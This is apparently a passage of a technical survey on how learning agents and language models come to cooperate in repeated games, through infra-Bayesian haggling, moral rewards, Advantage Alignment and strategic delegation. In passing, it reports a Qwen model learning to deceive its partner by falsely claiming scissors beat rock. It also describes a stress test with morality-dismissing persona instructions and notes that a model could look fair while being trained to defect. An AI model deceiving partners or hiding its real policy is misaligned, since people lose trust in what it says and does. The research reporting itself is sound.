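Each hypothesis specifies which moves the partner might make in each situation, given the agent's own action. A hypothesis's *value* is the highest payoff the agent can guarantee if the hypothesis is true. The table gives some values in the running example for an agent patient enough to care only about its long-run average payoff. One of the hypotheses is that the partner plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move.

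| Hypothesis about the partner | Agent's best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It always cooperates | Always defect | 5 |
| It cooperates unless the agent defected in both of the last two rounds | Defect every second round | 4.5 |
| It plays tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 4 |
| It cooperates every second round, whatever the agent does | Always defect | 3.5 |
| It might do anything | Always defect | 2 |

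The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses and a prior probability for each, and then follows four steps:

1. It discards every hypothesis that the partner's moves have contradicted.
2. It finds the remaining hypotheses with the highest value.
3. If several are tied, it picks one at random, in proportion to their prior probabilities.
4. It plays the best plan for that hypothesis until the partner makes a move that the hypothesis rules out, and then returns to step 1.

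The list always includes the hypothesis that the partner might do anything. No move can contradict that hypothesis, so the list is never empty.

Against a permanent defector, the agent discards the more ambitious hypotheses and eventually defects, earning 2 a round. Against tit-for-tat, it can discard hypotheses until it cooperates, earning 4 a round. If the partner always cooperates, the first hypothesis in the table never fails, and the agent exploits the partner for as long as they play.

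### Two haggling agents in the prisoner's dilemma

An agent's *demand* is the value of the hypothesis it is acting on. When two of these agents meet, both begin with a demand of 5 and defect, so both agents' first hypotheses fail in round 1. They move on to hypotheses with slightly lower values, in which the partner cooperates most of the time and tolerates some defection. These fail too, because each agent defects more than the other's hypothesis allows.

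Two agents can both succeed only if some pattern of play gives each at least what it demands. In the running example, the two payoffs never add up to more than 8, so two agents that each demand 4.5 can't both succeed. An agent that demands 4.5 can succeed if its partner demands no more than 2.5.

The result depends on how quickly each agent's demand falls. The prior affects this speed because each agent lists only hypotheses that are simple enough by its own standard, so two agents may have different numbers of ambitious hypotheses to get through. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* describes the outcomes below, shown with the running payoffs and an illustrative split in the second row.

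| Agents' priors | Pattern they settle on | Payoffs to agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Both always cooperate | 4 and 4 |
| Agent 1 has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses | Both cooperate in four rounds out of five, and agent 2 exploits agent 1 in the fifth | 3.4 and 4.2 |
| Agent 1 has far fewer | Both always defect | 2 and 2 |
| Agent 1 has far fewer (less likely outcome) | Agent 1 always cooperates, and agent 2 cooperates every third round | 2 and 4.67 |

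In the last two cases, agent 1's demand has fallen to 2 while agent 2 still demands much more. One of agent 1's remaining hypotheses, that its partner might do anything, is simple and so has a high prior probability. Once agent 1 picks this hypothesis, it defects for good, and agent 2 then has to lower its demand to 2 as well. An agent therefore gets a higher payoff if it lowers its demand a little later than its partner does, but waiting much longer probably ends in mutual defection.

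### Passwords

Demands of 4 and 4 are compatible, but the agents still have to start cooperating at the same time. If agent 1 tries the hypothesis "my partner cooperates as long as I do" while agent 2 is still defecting, the hypothesis fails and agent 1 discards it permanently, even though it might have described agent 2 well a few rounds later.

*Password hypotheses* give the agents many more chances. One example is "if I defect twice, my partner will then cooperate for as long as I do", where the two defections are the password. The partner may do anything while the agent is entering the password, so the hypothesis can fail only once the agent has finished and expects cooperation. A patient agent values every such hypothesis at 4, because a few bad rounds at the start hardly affect its total.

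The agents only have to finish their passwords in the same round. They don't have to use the same password or know each other's. In this example, agent 1 starts with the password DD and agent 2 with DDDCD (C for cooperate, D for defect), and no earlier play has ruled out the passwords they use.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | D | D | C | D | C | C |
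| Agent 2 | D | D | D | C | D | C |

Agent 1 finishes its password after round 2 and cooperates in round 3, but agent 2 is still entering its password and defects. Agent 1 discards DD and tries DC in rounds 4 and 5. Both agents have now finished, so both cooperate in round 6. From then on, each agent's cooperation fits the other's hypothesis, and neither has an unrefuted hypothesis with a higher value left to try.

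There are 1,024 passwords of ten moves, and each extra move doubles the number. If the passwords vary enough in length, the gap between the agents' finishing times shifts like a random walk, and they should finish together before they run out of passwords. A pattern such as the one that yields 3.4 and 4.2 is harder to reach, because the agents must also agree on which round in five is for exploitation. They may also have used up some passwords by then, since an agent can accidentally play a password's moves while testing another hypothesis.

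### The proof and the conjecture

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves a guarantee for a single agent. If one of the agent's hypotheses is true of its partner, then the agent's average payoff is at least the value of that hypothesis in the limit as the discount factor δ approaches 1.

The proof relies on the agent's optimism. Until the agent reaches a true hypothesis, it acts only on hypotheses with a value at least as high as the true one's. As long as the hypothesis it is acting on hasn't failed, the agent earns about that hypothesis's value in all but a limited number of rounds. The list of hypotheses is finite, so these exceptions together make little difference to a patient agent.

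With H hypotheses, at most N situations in each, and a difference of D between the highest and lowest payoffs, the shortfall is at most

3(1 − δ) × H × N² × D.

For 1,000 hypotheses with up to ten situations each and D = 4, this bound is 1.2 million times 1 − δ. It falls to 0.1 only when δ is within about one twelve-millionth of 1. The actual shortfall may be much smaller, but the proof gives a useful guarantee only for extremely patient agents.

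When two haggling agents meet, the only hypothesis certain to be true in advance is that the partner might do anything. The proof therefore guarantees each of them a payoff of only 2. The case for cooperation rests on a conjecture, supported by informal arguments, that two such agents settle into one of two kinds of pattern. The first is close to *Pareto-optimal*, where a Pareto-optimal pattern is one that no other pattern can improve on for one player without giving the other less. In the second, one agent gets only its security level and the other plays a best reply to it. Mutual defection is of the second kind, so proving the conjecture wouldn't rule it out.

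In a review posted with *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Kosoy says she is hardly impartial because the post builds on her work. She considers the idea potentially important because the folk theorem allows so many outcomes in a repeated game, whereas haggling would typically lead two players to an efficient one. But she calls the argument "pretty informal" and says there isn't yet even a rigorous conjecture. Nobody seems to have published a proof or a simulation of two haggling agents since then. The learner that Aryal and colleagues built handles only problems in which earlier rounds don't change the current situation, so it can't represent a partner that plays tit-for-tat.

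With three players, the outcome can be inefficient. In one example from the post, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. If they ask for 3, 3 and 1, or for 1, 1 and 3, they get what they asked for. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they each get 2 and Charlie gets nothing. Any other combination gives everyone nothing. If all three start at 3 and lower their demands at the same rate, Alice and Bob stop at 2, although 3, 3 and 1 would have been better for everyone.

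### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee requires that the agent can undo its mistakes, so that testing one hypothesis doesn't ruin its chances under another. A grim-trigger partner breaks this assumption. A haggling agent starts with its most ambitious hypothesis and defects in round 1, and the partner never cooperates again. The slot machines with the hidden trap pose a similar danger, because an agent that first tried the hypothesis that the world is safe would discover the trap by losing 1,000.

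Hypotheses in the current version also can't include probabilities. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat but makes a mistake in 1% of rounds. Mistakes eventually contradict every hypothesis that rules out any of the partner's moves in a recurring situation. The remaining hypotheses guarantee the agent no more than 2, so it defects against a partner that would nearly always have returned its cooperation. Two agents that have reached mutual cooperation have the same problem, because each mistaken defection makes the other agent discard its current password. To fix this, the agent would need a statistical test for when the evidence against a hypothesis is strong enough to discard it, which *Infra-Bayesian haggling* leaves to future work.

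The agent must also choose optimistically among its hypotheses. If it planned for the worst case across the whole list, the hypothesis that the partner might do anything would determine every choice, and the agent would defect from the first round. The post calls its reliance on this kind of algorithm the biggest obstacle to a natural theory, and expresses the hope that a more general condition can replace it.

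Finally, the two agents have to keep playing each other. If each agent met a new partner every round, finishing a password at the same time as one partner wouldn't secure the next one's cooperation. The two agents can have different priors and different lists of hypotheses, and they don't need a shared oracle.

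## Language models trained with moral rewards

The learners described so far start with no habits, so their behaviour comes from the reward and the game. A language model already has habits from text and earlier training, and its prompt can give it a goal that conflicts with its reward. If it cooperates after training, it may have learned the utility the designer intended, or only a habit that earned reward in the training game.

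### Moral rewards for small learners

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried several moral rewards on pairs of Q-learners before anyone in the group applied them to a language model. Three of them are:

utilitarian reward = own payoff + partner's payoff

rule-based reward = −5 if the agent defects after a round in which its partner cooperated, and 0 otherwise

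equality reward = 1 − (difference between the payoffs)/(sum of the payoffs).

The utilitarian reward is twice the average-based utility. The rule-based reward ignores payoffs and enforces the norm "do not defect against a cooperator". In the running example, the rewards are:

| Agent | Partner | Utilitarian | Rule-based, if the partner last cooperated | Rule-based, if the partner last defected | Equality |
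|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 6 | −5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Defects | Defects | 4 | −5 | 0 | 1 |

Like the equality rule that Woodgate and Ajmeri used, the equality reward doesn't distinguish mutual cooperation from mutual defection.

Tennant and colleagues ran each pairing of learners 100 times. The learners played 10,000 rounds with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, remembered one round, and explored less over time. Selfish learners always ended up defecting. Utilitarian and rule-based learners cooperated with each other in every run, and a selfish partner exploited them in every run.

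The utilitarian learner keeps cooperating with a partner that exploits it for the same reason an averaging agent does. That reason does not apply to the rule-based learner, which earns 0 for either move after its partner defects. Its estimates for both moves therefore stay at their starting value of 0, and its cooperation with a selfish partner probably comes from how the program breaks ties.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two equality learners ended in mutual defection in half the runs. In a stag hunt, they did so in 48% of runs, compared with 36% for two selfish learners. Equality learners also exploited the cooperative agents in 15–20% of prisoner's dilemma runs, though Tennant and colleagues found that with longer training they slowly moved to cooperation. The reward explains why they would stop exploiting a cooperator, because exploitation scores 0.4 with these payoffs and matching the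 cooperator's move scores 1. But it gives two equality learners no reason to leave mutual defection, which already scores 1.

A fourth agent received 5 whenever it cooperated, whatever its partner did, and a fifth received an equal mix of this reward (rescaled to 1) and the equality reward. The mix didn't protect the agent from exploitation, because cooperating with a defector earned it 0.7, while defecting against one earned only 0.5.

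### Training a language model in the dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, with the utilitarian and rule-based rewards. They gave the model a payoff table and both players' previous moves, and asked it to reply with one of two labels, "action1" or "action2". The prompt didn't mention the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation or defection.

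The model was always asked which action would earn it the most points, even when the training reward was moral. The moral reward therefore had to override the selfish goal in the prompt.

Training used proximal policy optimisation, the same algorithm as in the Melting Pot experiments, and adjusted about 5% of the model's parameters. Each run had 1,000 episodes. In each episode, the model played five rounds against its main opponent, a program that played tit-for-tat. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0. The penalty was 3 for breaking the rule and 6 for any answer other than the two labels.

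Besides the two moral rewards, Tennant and colleagues tried rewarding the model with its own payoff alone and with its own payoff combined with the rule penalty. For each reward, the table compares the move that earns the most in the current round with what the model learned in five runs.

| Reward | Best move if the partner last cooperated | Best move if the partner last defected | What the model learned against tit-for-tat |
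|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defect | Defect | To defect |
| Utilitarian | Cooperate | Cooperate | Mutual cooperation |
| Rule-based | Cooperate | Either | Almost never to defect against a cooperator, and to cooperate more generally |
| Own payoff with rule penalty | Cooperate | Defect | To avoid defecting against a cooperator, while cooperating about half the time overall |

The last reward turns the model into a tit-for-tat player. Defecting raises its payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, but incurs a penalty of 3 if the partner cooperated in the previous round. Two tit-for-tat players keep cooperating if both cooperated at the start, keep defecting if both defected, and take turns exploiting each other if only one cooperated. Each episode began from a random pair of previous moves, so a perfect tit-for-tat player would cooperate half the time on average, as the model did.

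More surprisingly, the model learned to defect when the reward was its own payoff. With these payoffs, a player with a discount factor above 1/3 does better against tit-for-tat by cooperating, although Tennant and colleagues call defection a classic equilibrium against it. The model probably learned to defect because the training credited each answer only with the reward from its own round. This gave the model the incentives of a player with a discount factor of 0, for whom defection is dominant.

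Training two copies of the model against each other, instead of against tit-for-tat, made little difference to the results for the own-payoff and rule-based rewards but led to slightly more defection for the other two.

The researchers also trained models on their own payoff for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for 500 more. During training, these models became more cooperative but stayed less cooperative than models that had received the moral reward throughout. In later tests, the two groups played similarly. Moral rewards can therefore undo a selfish strategy, at least when the selfish training has been short.

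### Habits and goals in other games

To find out what the models had learned, Tennant and colleagues tested them without further training in the prisoner's dilemma and four other games. The partner moved at random, and the prompt used two new labels, "action3" and "action4".

Models trained on the rule generalized it well. They almost never defected against a partner that had just cooperated, whatever the payoffs were. They mostly defected after a partner's defection, which the rule allows.

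Models trained on the sum of payoffs cooperated nearly all the time in every game, including one where cooperation lowers the sum. In that game, both players get 4 if they both defect, 1 if they both cooperate, and 0 if their moves differ. Against a random partner, the players' combined payoff averages 1 if the model cooperates and 4 if it defects, so a model maximising the sum would defect. These models had learned to cooperate, which was the best policy in the training game, and kept doing so when it no longer maximised the sum.

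The models' choices also depended on the action labels. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original two labels, the model trained on its own payoff kept choosing the label that used to mean defection, so it now cooperated. The moral models also kept choosing their old label, and so defected. Reversing the order of both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect, but smaller changes to the order had little effect.

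The models also played much as before when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table. When the prompt gave no payoffs and the choice was whether to help a flatmate clean or wait for the flatmate to do it alone, their answers were closer to random but still leaned towards the behaviour their reward had encouraged.

*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove that the models learned a general moral principle. The label tests support this criticism. The result for the rule "do not defect against a cooperator" is the better evidence of transfer, but the rule requires the same move in every game, so a model can follow it without understanding the payoffs. The utilitarian reward is a stricter test because the right move changes with the game.

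The rule is also easier to use outside the laboratory because it requires only a record of the partner's last move, while the utilitarian reward requires the trainer to know both players' payoffs.

### When morality costs payoff

Larger language models have usually had general training in good behaviour before they play any games. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested such models without adding a moral reward. Its MoralSim framework places them in repeated games with a strong moral context, where the moral choice can conflict with the model's own interest or survival.

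No model behaved morally throughout. Lapses were particularly common in the prisoner's dilemma and when the other player behaved questionably. GPT-4o-mini had the highest morality score, and Qwen-3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest. More capable models have since replaced all three, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

A model can cooperate much more in a milder setting. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) found that Gemma-2-27B, a larger relative of the model that Tennant and colleagues trained, cooperated in more than 95% of rounds against tit-for-tat before any moral training. This left little room for a reward to increase cooperation in that game. Singh instead investigated whether moral training in the prisoner's dilemma makes a model's choices elsewhere harder to corrupt.

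Singh compared two ways of adding a moral reward to the game's payoff. One was based on the model's action, using a rule like the one above, and the other on the reasons the model gave. For the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, scored each explanation from 0 to 4, depending on whether it applied duty-based ethics consistently, was well reasoned and supported the chosen action.

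The test used 30 short stories that each offered four choices. The researcher had rated every choice in advance for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and fairness, on a scale from 0 (most ethical) to 1 (least ethical). The models were given each story with and without added instructions to adopt a persona that dismisses ordinary morality. The table shows how much the average score worsened with these instructions.

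| Model | No extra training | Own payoff only | With reward for moral actions | With reward for moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 0.061 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.046 | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.027 |

Both moral rewards made the largest model much more resistant, by almost the same amount. The results for Gemma-2-9B are in the same direction but less certain, and the differences for Llama are too small to draw a conclusion from 30 stories.

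Singh then repeated the test on the largest model with 205 stories and five training runs for each reward. This time a quarter of the training episodes also included persona instructions. The score worsened by 0.175 without training, 0.045 after training on moral actions and 0.030 after training on moral reasoning. Control models received random rewards between 0 and 4 and the same persona instructions. Their scores worsened by 0.168, so practice with the instructions doesn't explain why the models trained with moral rewards did better.

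The control is more convincing for the reasoning reward, because the judge's scores covered the same range and also arrived after every answer. The model defected so rarely that only 10 of 3,040 answers in a training run would have received a positive action reward. So few rewards seem unlikely to teach a moral principle. Singh accepts that any equally rare reward might have had part of the same effect, but didn't test one. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human judgments either, so the model may just have learned to get high scores from the judge.

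Training with either moral reward in the first experiment lowered Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on a separate set of 200 moral questions from 78% to 66.5%. Role-play as a named fictional character remained partly effective after moral training, although the model became resistant to most other personas.

### Changing the learning rule instead of the reward

A designer can also keep the agent's own payoff as the reward and change how the agent learns from it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models cooperated somewhat at first, but ordinary learning drove all of them towards defection.

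The Gemma2-2b-it experiment probably credited each move only with its immediate payoff, but this training also counted later payoffs, using a discount factor of 0.9. Its models still defected because ordinary learning, like the Q-learning described earlier, ignores how an agent's moves influence what its partner learns.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues published LOLA, an algorithm that includes the partner's next learning step in the agent's own update. Small neural networks trained this way learned tit-for-tat. However, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes LOLA impractical for language models.

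Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment. It assumes that the partner tends to choose actions that it expects to pay well. A move's *advantage* is how much better a player does after that move than it would on average. Ordinary learning makes a move more likely when the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

credit for a move = own advantage + β × δ × partner's advantage × recent record.

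The *recent record* is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, with older rounds discounted by δ. The parameter β sets the strength of the new term, which gives extra credit to moves that help the partner if recent rounds have gone well for the agent, and to moves that hurt the partner if they have gone badly.

The effect is easiest to see in the running example if we ignore consequences for later rounds. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If both moves are equally likely, cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1.5 for the partner, and defecting has the opposite values. Suppose β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and the agent's only earlier advantage was 2, from the round before. The recent record is then 1.8, and cooperating gets a credit of −0.5 + 0.45 × 1.5 × 1.8, or about 0.72. If the earlier advantage was −2, the credit is about −1.72. A positive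 credit makes cooperation more likely and a negative credit makes it less likely, so the agent learns to reciprocate.

The extra term resembles a pattern that Charness and Rabin found in people, who cared less about someone who had misbehaved. But here it comes from a calculation about the agent's own future payoff, because a partner that gains after treating the agent well is more likely to treat it well again.

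In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen-2.5-7B models trained this way averaged 2.96 a round with each other over three training runs, close to the 3 from steady cooperation. Against a program that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too. Models trained with β set to 0 earned 1 a round with each other, the payoff from mutual defection. However, a prompt was enough to make an untrained model play much like tit-for-tat in this simple game.

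The prompt was not enough in a harder game, in which two players exchange messages each round and then claim shares of ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, but neither knows at first who values them more. The players average 50 each if they tell the truth and let the one who values the coins more take them all, and 27.5 each if both always claim everything. The table compares the two rewards and the two learning rules in this game.

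| Reward and learning rule | Average payoff with the same kind of agent | Payoff against an ordinary selfish learner | That selfish learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff, ordinary learning | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of payoffs, ordinary learning | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Own payoff, Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents rewarded with the sum did best among themselves and worst against a selfish learner. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation but were hard to exploit. They were still selfish enough to exploit the agents rewarded with the sum, earning 44.9 against 37.1.

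Resistance to exploitation matters because a partner can keep learning. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort. In their game, rock-paper-scissors hands determined which player valued the coins more, and the Qwen model learned to exploit its partner, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. When the fixed partner was an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, an ordinary selfish learner found that cooperating earned the highest reward.

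The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs in the coin game ended in greedy play. With the same settings, all three runs using Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down and produced malformed answers. If β is too large, an agent can earn credit by doing badly itself and then hurting its partner, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. The trainer must also know both agents' rewards during training, which is unlikely if competing companies own the agents, though the finished agent doesn't need this information.

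### The smaller payoff as a reward

None of these experiments trained a language model with the smaller of the two payoffs as its reward. Tennant and colleagues calculated this minimum for their small learners in 2023, but only to measure outcomes. In Gallego's experiment with automated research, language models wrote programs that raised the smallest return, but the experiment did not use this score to train the models.

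The method used for Gemma2-2b-it would probably have trouble with this reward. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, the payoffs are those of the running example, and training credits each move only with the reward from its own round. The partner copies the model's last move. If the model last cooperated, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 1. If it last defected, defecting earns 2 and cooperating earns 1. Training would therefore teach the model to repeat its previous move, and a model that started by defecting would keep defecting.

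Crediting each move with the rewards from later rounds would solve this. After a defection, the model could accept 1 instead of 2 for one round and then earn 4 in each later round, which is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/3. Another option is to start with a model that already cooperates most of the time, as Gemma-2-27B did, and train it against a copy of itself. The copy would cooperate far more often than one round in four, the rate above which cooperation is the better choice under this reward.

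## Designers who choose their agents' utility functions

When two designers who each want the highest payoff for themselves choose their agents' utility functions, economists call it *strategic delegation*. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, mention a classic case in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. A firm earns more profit if it pays its manager for sales as well as profits, provided the rival managers know about the contract, because they then expect the manager to produce a lot and produce less themselves. Similarly, a designer can gain from an agent that doesn't simply maximise the designer's payoff, because the agent's utility can change what the partner does.

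### Three types that know each other

In the table, each designer chooses an own-payoff, average-based or minimum-based agent. The agents know each other's type and play one round. Each entry is the payoff to the row agent's designer, assuming that two minimum-based agents settle on cooperation.

| | Own-payoff partner | Average-based partner | Minimum-based partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-payoff agent | 2 | 5 | 2 |
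| Average-based agent | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Minimum-based agent | 2 | 4 | 4 |

An own-payoff agent always defects, and an average-based agent always cooperates. A minimum-based agent matches its partner, so it defects against an own-payoff agent and cooperates with an average-based one.

Two average-based agents earn their designers 4 each, but this pair of choices isn't an equilibrium, because either designer can get 5 by switching to an own-payoff agent, leaving the other with 1. If these were the only two types, the designers would face the same prisoner's dilemma as their agents, with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1. Choosing an average-based agent would be cooperation, and choosing an own-payoff agent would be defection.

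The designers of the language models that Piche and colleagues trained to share coins are in a similar position. A selfish agent earned more than one that maximised the sum of both agents' rewards, whichever kind of partner it had, but the advantage was very small when the partner maximised the sum.

It is an equilibrium for both designers to choose minimum-based agents. A designer who switches to an own-payoff agent gets 2 instead of 4, because the partner now defects. One who switches to an average-based agent still gets 4. Two own-payoff agents are also an equilibrium, since a designer who switches to a minimum-based agent still gets 2 and one who switches to an average-based agent gets only 1. If one designer must choose first and publish its choice, it should pick a minimum-based agent. The other designer then does best by choosing an agent that cooperates.

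The same reasoning applies to any agent that matches its partner, including one with enough guilt and little concern for a partner that is ahead. Averaging can also be safe if the payoff from mutual defection is high enough. With P = 3.5, an average-based agent also matches its partner, so two average-based agents that settle on cooperation are an equilibrium. A designer who switches to an agent that maximizes its own payoff gets 3.5 instead of 4.

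### How exploiters get in

With the original payoffs, nothing keeps designers using minimum-based agents once everyone has them. Suppose many designers' agents meet at random, and designers sometimes copy agents that earn more than their own. Starting from all minimum-based agents, a designer can switch to an average-based agent without earning less, and others may do the same by chance. When a share a of the agents is average-based, a newly arrived own-payoff agent earns 5 from those and 2 from the rest, or 2 + 3a on average, which is more than 4 once a passes 2/3.

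The exploiters hurt average-based agents, which get 1 from each meeting with them, more than minimum-based agents, which get 2. As designers abandon averaging, the exploiters run out of agents to exploit, and the remaining minimum-based agents can recover. If no minimum-based agents remain, own-payoff agents take over and everyone earns 2. Minimum-based agents could still return, because they also earn 2 against own-payoff agents but earn 4 against each other.

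Two minimum-based agents may also fail to coordinate. If they reach mutual cooperation nine times in ten and mutual defection otherwise, each earns 3.8 on average. An average-based agent still earns 4 against a minimum-based partner, because its cooperation is predictable and the partner responds by cooperating too. Either designer would therefore switch to the average, and the other would then switch to own payoff to exploit the average-based agent. There is still an equilibrium with some cooperation, in which each designer chooses own payoff with probability 1/15, the average with probability 3/5 and the minimum with probability 1/3. Every type then earns 3.8 on average.

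### When types are hidden

A designer could claim that its agent is minimum-based but secretly have it maximise its own payoff. If the partner can't tell, it will treat the agent the same either way, so defecting earns the designer 1 more than cooperating.

In a population of cooperating minimum-based agents, a single hidden own-payoff agent earns 5 and the others earn about 4. Minimum-based agents keep cooperating as long as they expect more than a quarter of their partners to cooperate, so own-payoff agents keep their advantage until they make up three quarters of the population. When 70% of the population are own-payoff agents, they average 2.9 and the minimum-based agents average 1.9. Above three quarters, everyone defects and earns 2.

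In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) prove general results about this difference. In their model, people meet at random and play a two-person game according to their preferences, and the preferences that earn higher actual payoffs spread. This setup, which economists call the indirect evolutionary approach, also describes designers who judge agents by the payoffs they bring in.

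If people can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. In the running example, a population that always defects is therefore unstable, since newcomers can defect against it and cooperate with each other, as minimum-based agents do. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a population will reach a stable outcome.

If people can't see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the actual payoffs. Dekel and colleagues also prove that every strict equilibrium, in which any player who switches alone does worse, is stable. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and it is strict, so it is the only stable outcome when preferences are hidden.

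Their model also allows people to see each other's preferences some of the time. We can work out how often is enough in the running example. Suppose a minimum-based agent recognises an own-payoff partner with probability v and otherwise assumes that it is minimum-based too. A rare exploiter then gets 2 when its partner recognises it and 5 when it doesn't, or 5 − 3v on average. This is less than 4 if v is above 1/3. In general, the condition is

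v > (T − R)/(T − P),

which is the same threshold as for the discount factor when a selfish agent faces grim trigger. In both cases, defection brings T until the partner responds and P afterwards. With recognition, the response comes from knowing the agent's type, so it works even in a single round.

Partners need to see what drives the agent's behaviour. A designer can easily show another designer a language model's prompt, but the prompt may not reveal how the model will behave. The models that Tennant and colleagues trained with moral rewards cooperated even when they were asked which action would earn them the most points, and a designer could also train a model to defect and then show a prompt with instructions to be fair. The designer must also be unable to change the agent after the partner has inspected it.

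### Agents that meet their own kind

Cooperation can survive among hidden types if agents meet others like themselves more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull measure this with an *index of assortativity*, σ (unrelated to the earlier weight σ). When a new type is very rare, σ is the probability that a member of the common type meets another of the common type, minus the probability that a member of the new type meets one. If everyone meets at random, both probabilities are close to 1 and σ is 0. Between siblings, who may inherit a type from the same parent, σ is 1/2, so a member of the new type meets its own type half the time.

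Alger and Weibull ask which preferences survive when each person's preferences are private. Their answer is a type they call *homo moralis*, which has the utility

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × the payoff if the partner used the same strategy.

The weight κ (kappa) is the *degree of morality*. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, while one with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if everyone did the same, a rule that Alger and Weibull trace to Immanuel Kant. Their main result is that evolution selects a degree of morality equal to the index of assortativity.

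The formula itself helps explain why. A rare newcomer meets its own type with probability σ, and then both players use the newcomer's strategy. Otherwise it meets an established agent. Its expected payoff is therefore

(1 − σ) × payoff against an established agent + σ × payoff against its own strategy.

This is the utility of homo moralis with κ = σ. If the established agents have this utility, they already play a strategy that maximises a newcomer's expected payoff, so the newcomer can do no better than they do.

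In the running example, switching from defection to cooperation lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 but raises the payoff it would get if both players used its strategy by 2. The agent's utility changes by 2κ − (1 − κ), or 3κ − 1, so it cooperates if κ is above 1/3 and defects if κ is below it. Cooperation should therefore survive if σ is above 1/3. A rare defector among cooperators gets 2 against another defector and 5 against a cooperator, or 5 − 3σ on average, which is less than the 4 that cooperators get from each other if σ is above 1/3.

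In this game, homo moralis chooses the same action as an agent that gives its partner's payoff κ times the weight of its own. The value κ = 1/3 thus corresponds to the retained share of 3/4 that limits how selfish an agent can be. The two types differ when T = 8, where averaging agents' utility is highest if exactly one of them defects. An agent with κ = 1 instead chooses the strategy that would be best if both used it, which is to defect with probability 1/6.

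Selfish behaviour prevails when the index is 0, as Dekel and colleagues found. With any positive index, evolution selects against selfishness in many games, though in the running example a small degree of morality doesn't change what the agent does. *Heterogeneous evolutionary stable population under assortative matching* (Ayoubi and Thurm, 2017) shows that a population of several types can be evolutionarily stable when the degree of assortment is constant.

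A company that supplies many agents faces a similar choice because its agents may meet each other. Suppose a fraction f of their meetings are with the company's other agents, and no agent can tell who made its partner. If the company makes all its agents cooperate instead of defect, it gains 2 per agent in meetings between its own agents and loses 1 in the others. Cooperation is worthwhile if 2f > 1 − f, which again means f must be greater than 1/3. This holds even if the company cares only about its own agents' payoffs, as long as it gives them all the same policy.

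### Learners whose rewards evolve

Agents can also discover each other's type through repeated play. Dridi and Akçay (2016), in *Learning to cooperate*, modelled pairs of learners that stay together for many rounds. The learners' rewards are inherited traits, while the game's actual payoffs determine how many offspring they have. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator loses c and its partner gains b. With b = 3 and c = 1, each payoff is 2 less than in the running example.

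The zero point matters because each agent adds up the rewards it has received from each action, giving less weight to later rounds, and usually picks the action with the higher total. A positive reward therefore makes it more likely to repeat an action, and a negative reward makes it less likely. Two learners can settle into a fixed pair of actions only if both receive positive rewards from it. A Q-learner compares average rewards instead, so subtracting 2 from every payoff wouldn't change which action it prefers.

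Dridi and Akçay first compared four types, using + for a positive reward and − for a negative one.

| Type | Both cooperate | It is exploited | It exploits its partner | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | + | − | + | 0 |
| Other-regarding | + | + | − | − |
| Selfish | − | − | + | + |
| Manipulator | + | − | + | − |

The "realistic" type's rewards have the same signs as its actual payoffs, so it is closest to the own-payoff agents discussed so far. The "selfish" type is more extreme, because even mutual cooperation gives it a negative reward, and it always learns to defect. The other-regarding type learns to cooperate with every partner, as an averaging agent does in the running example.

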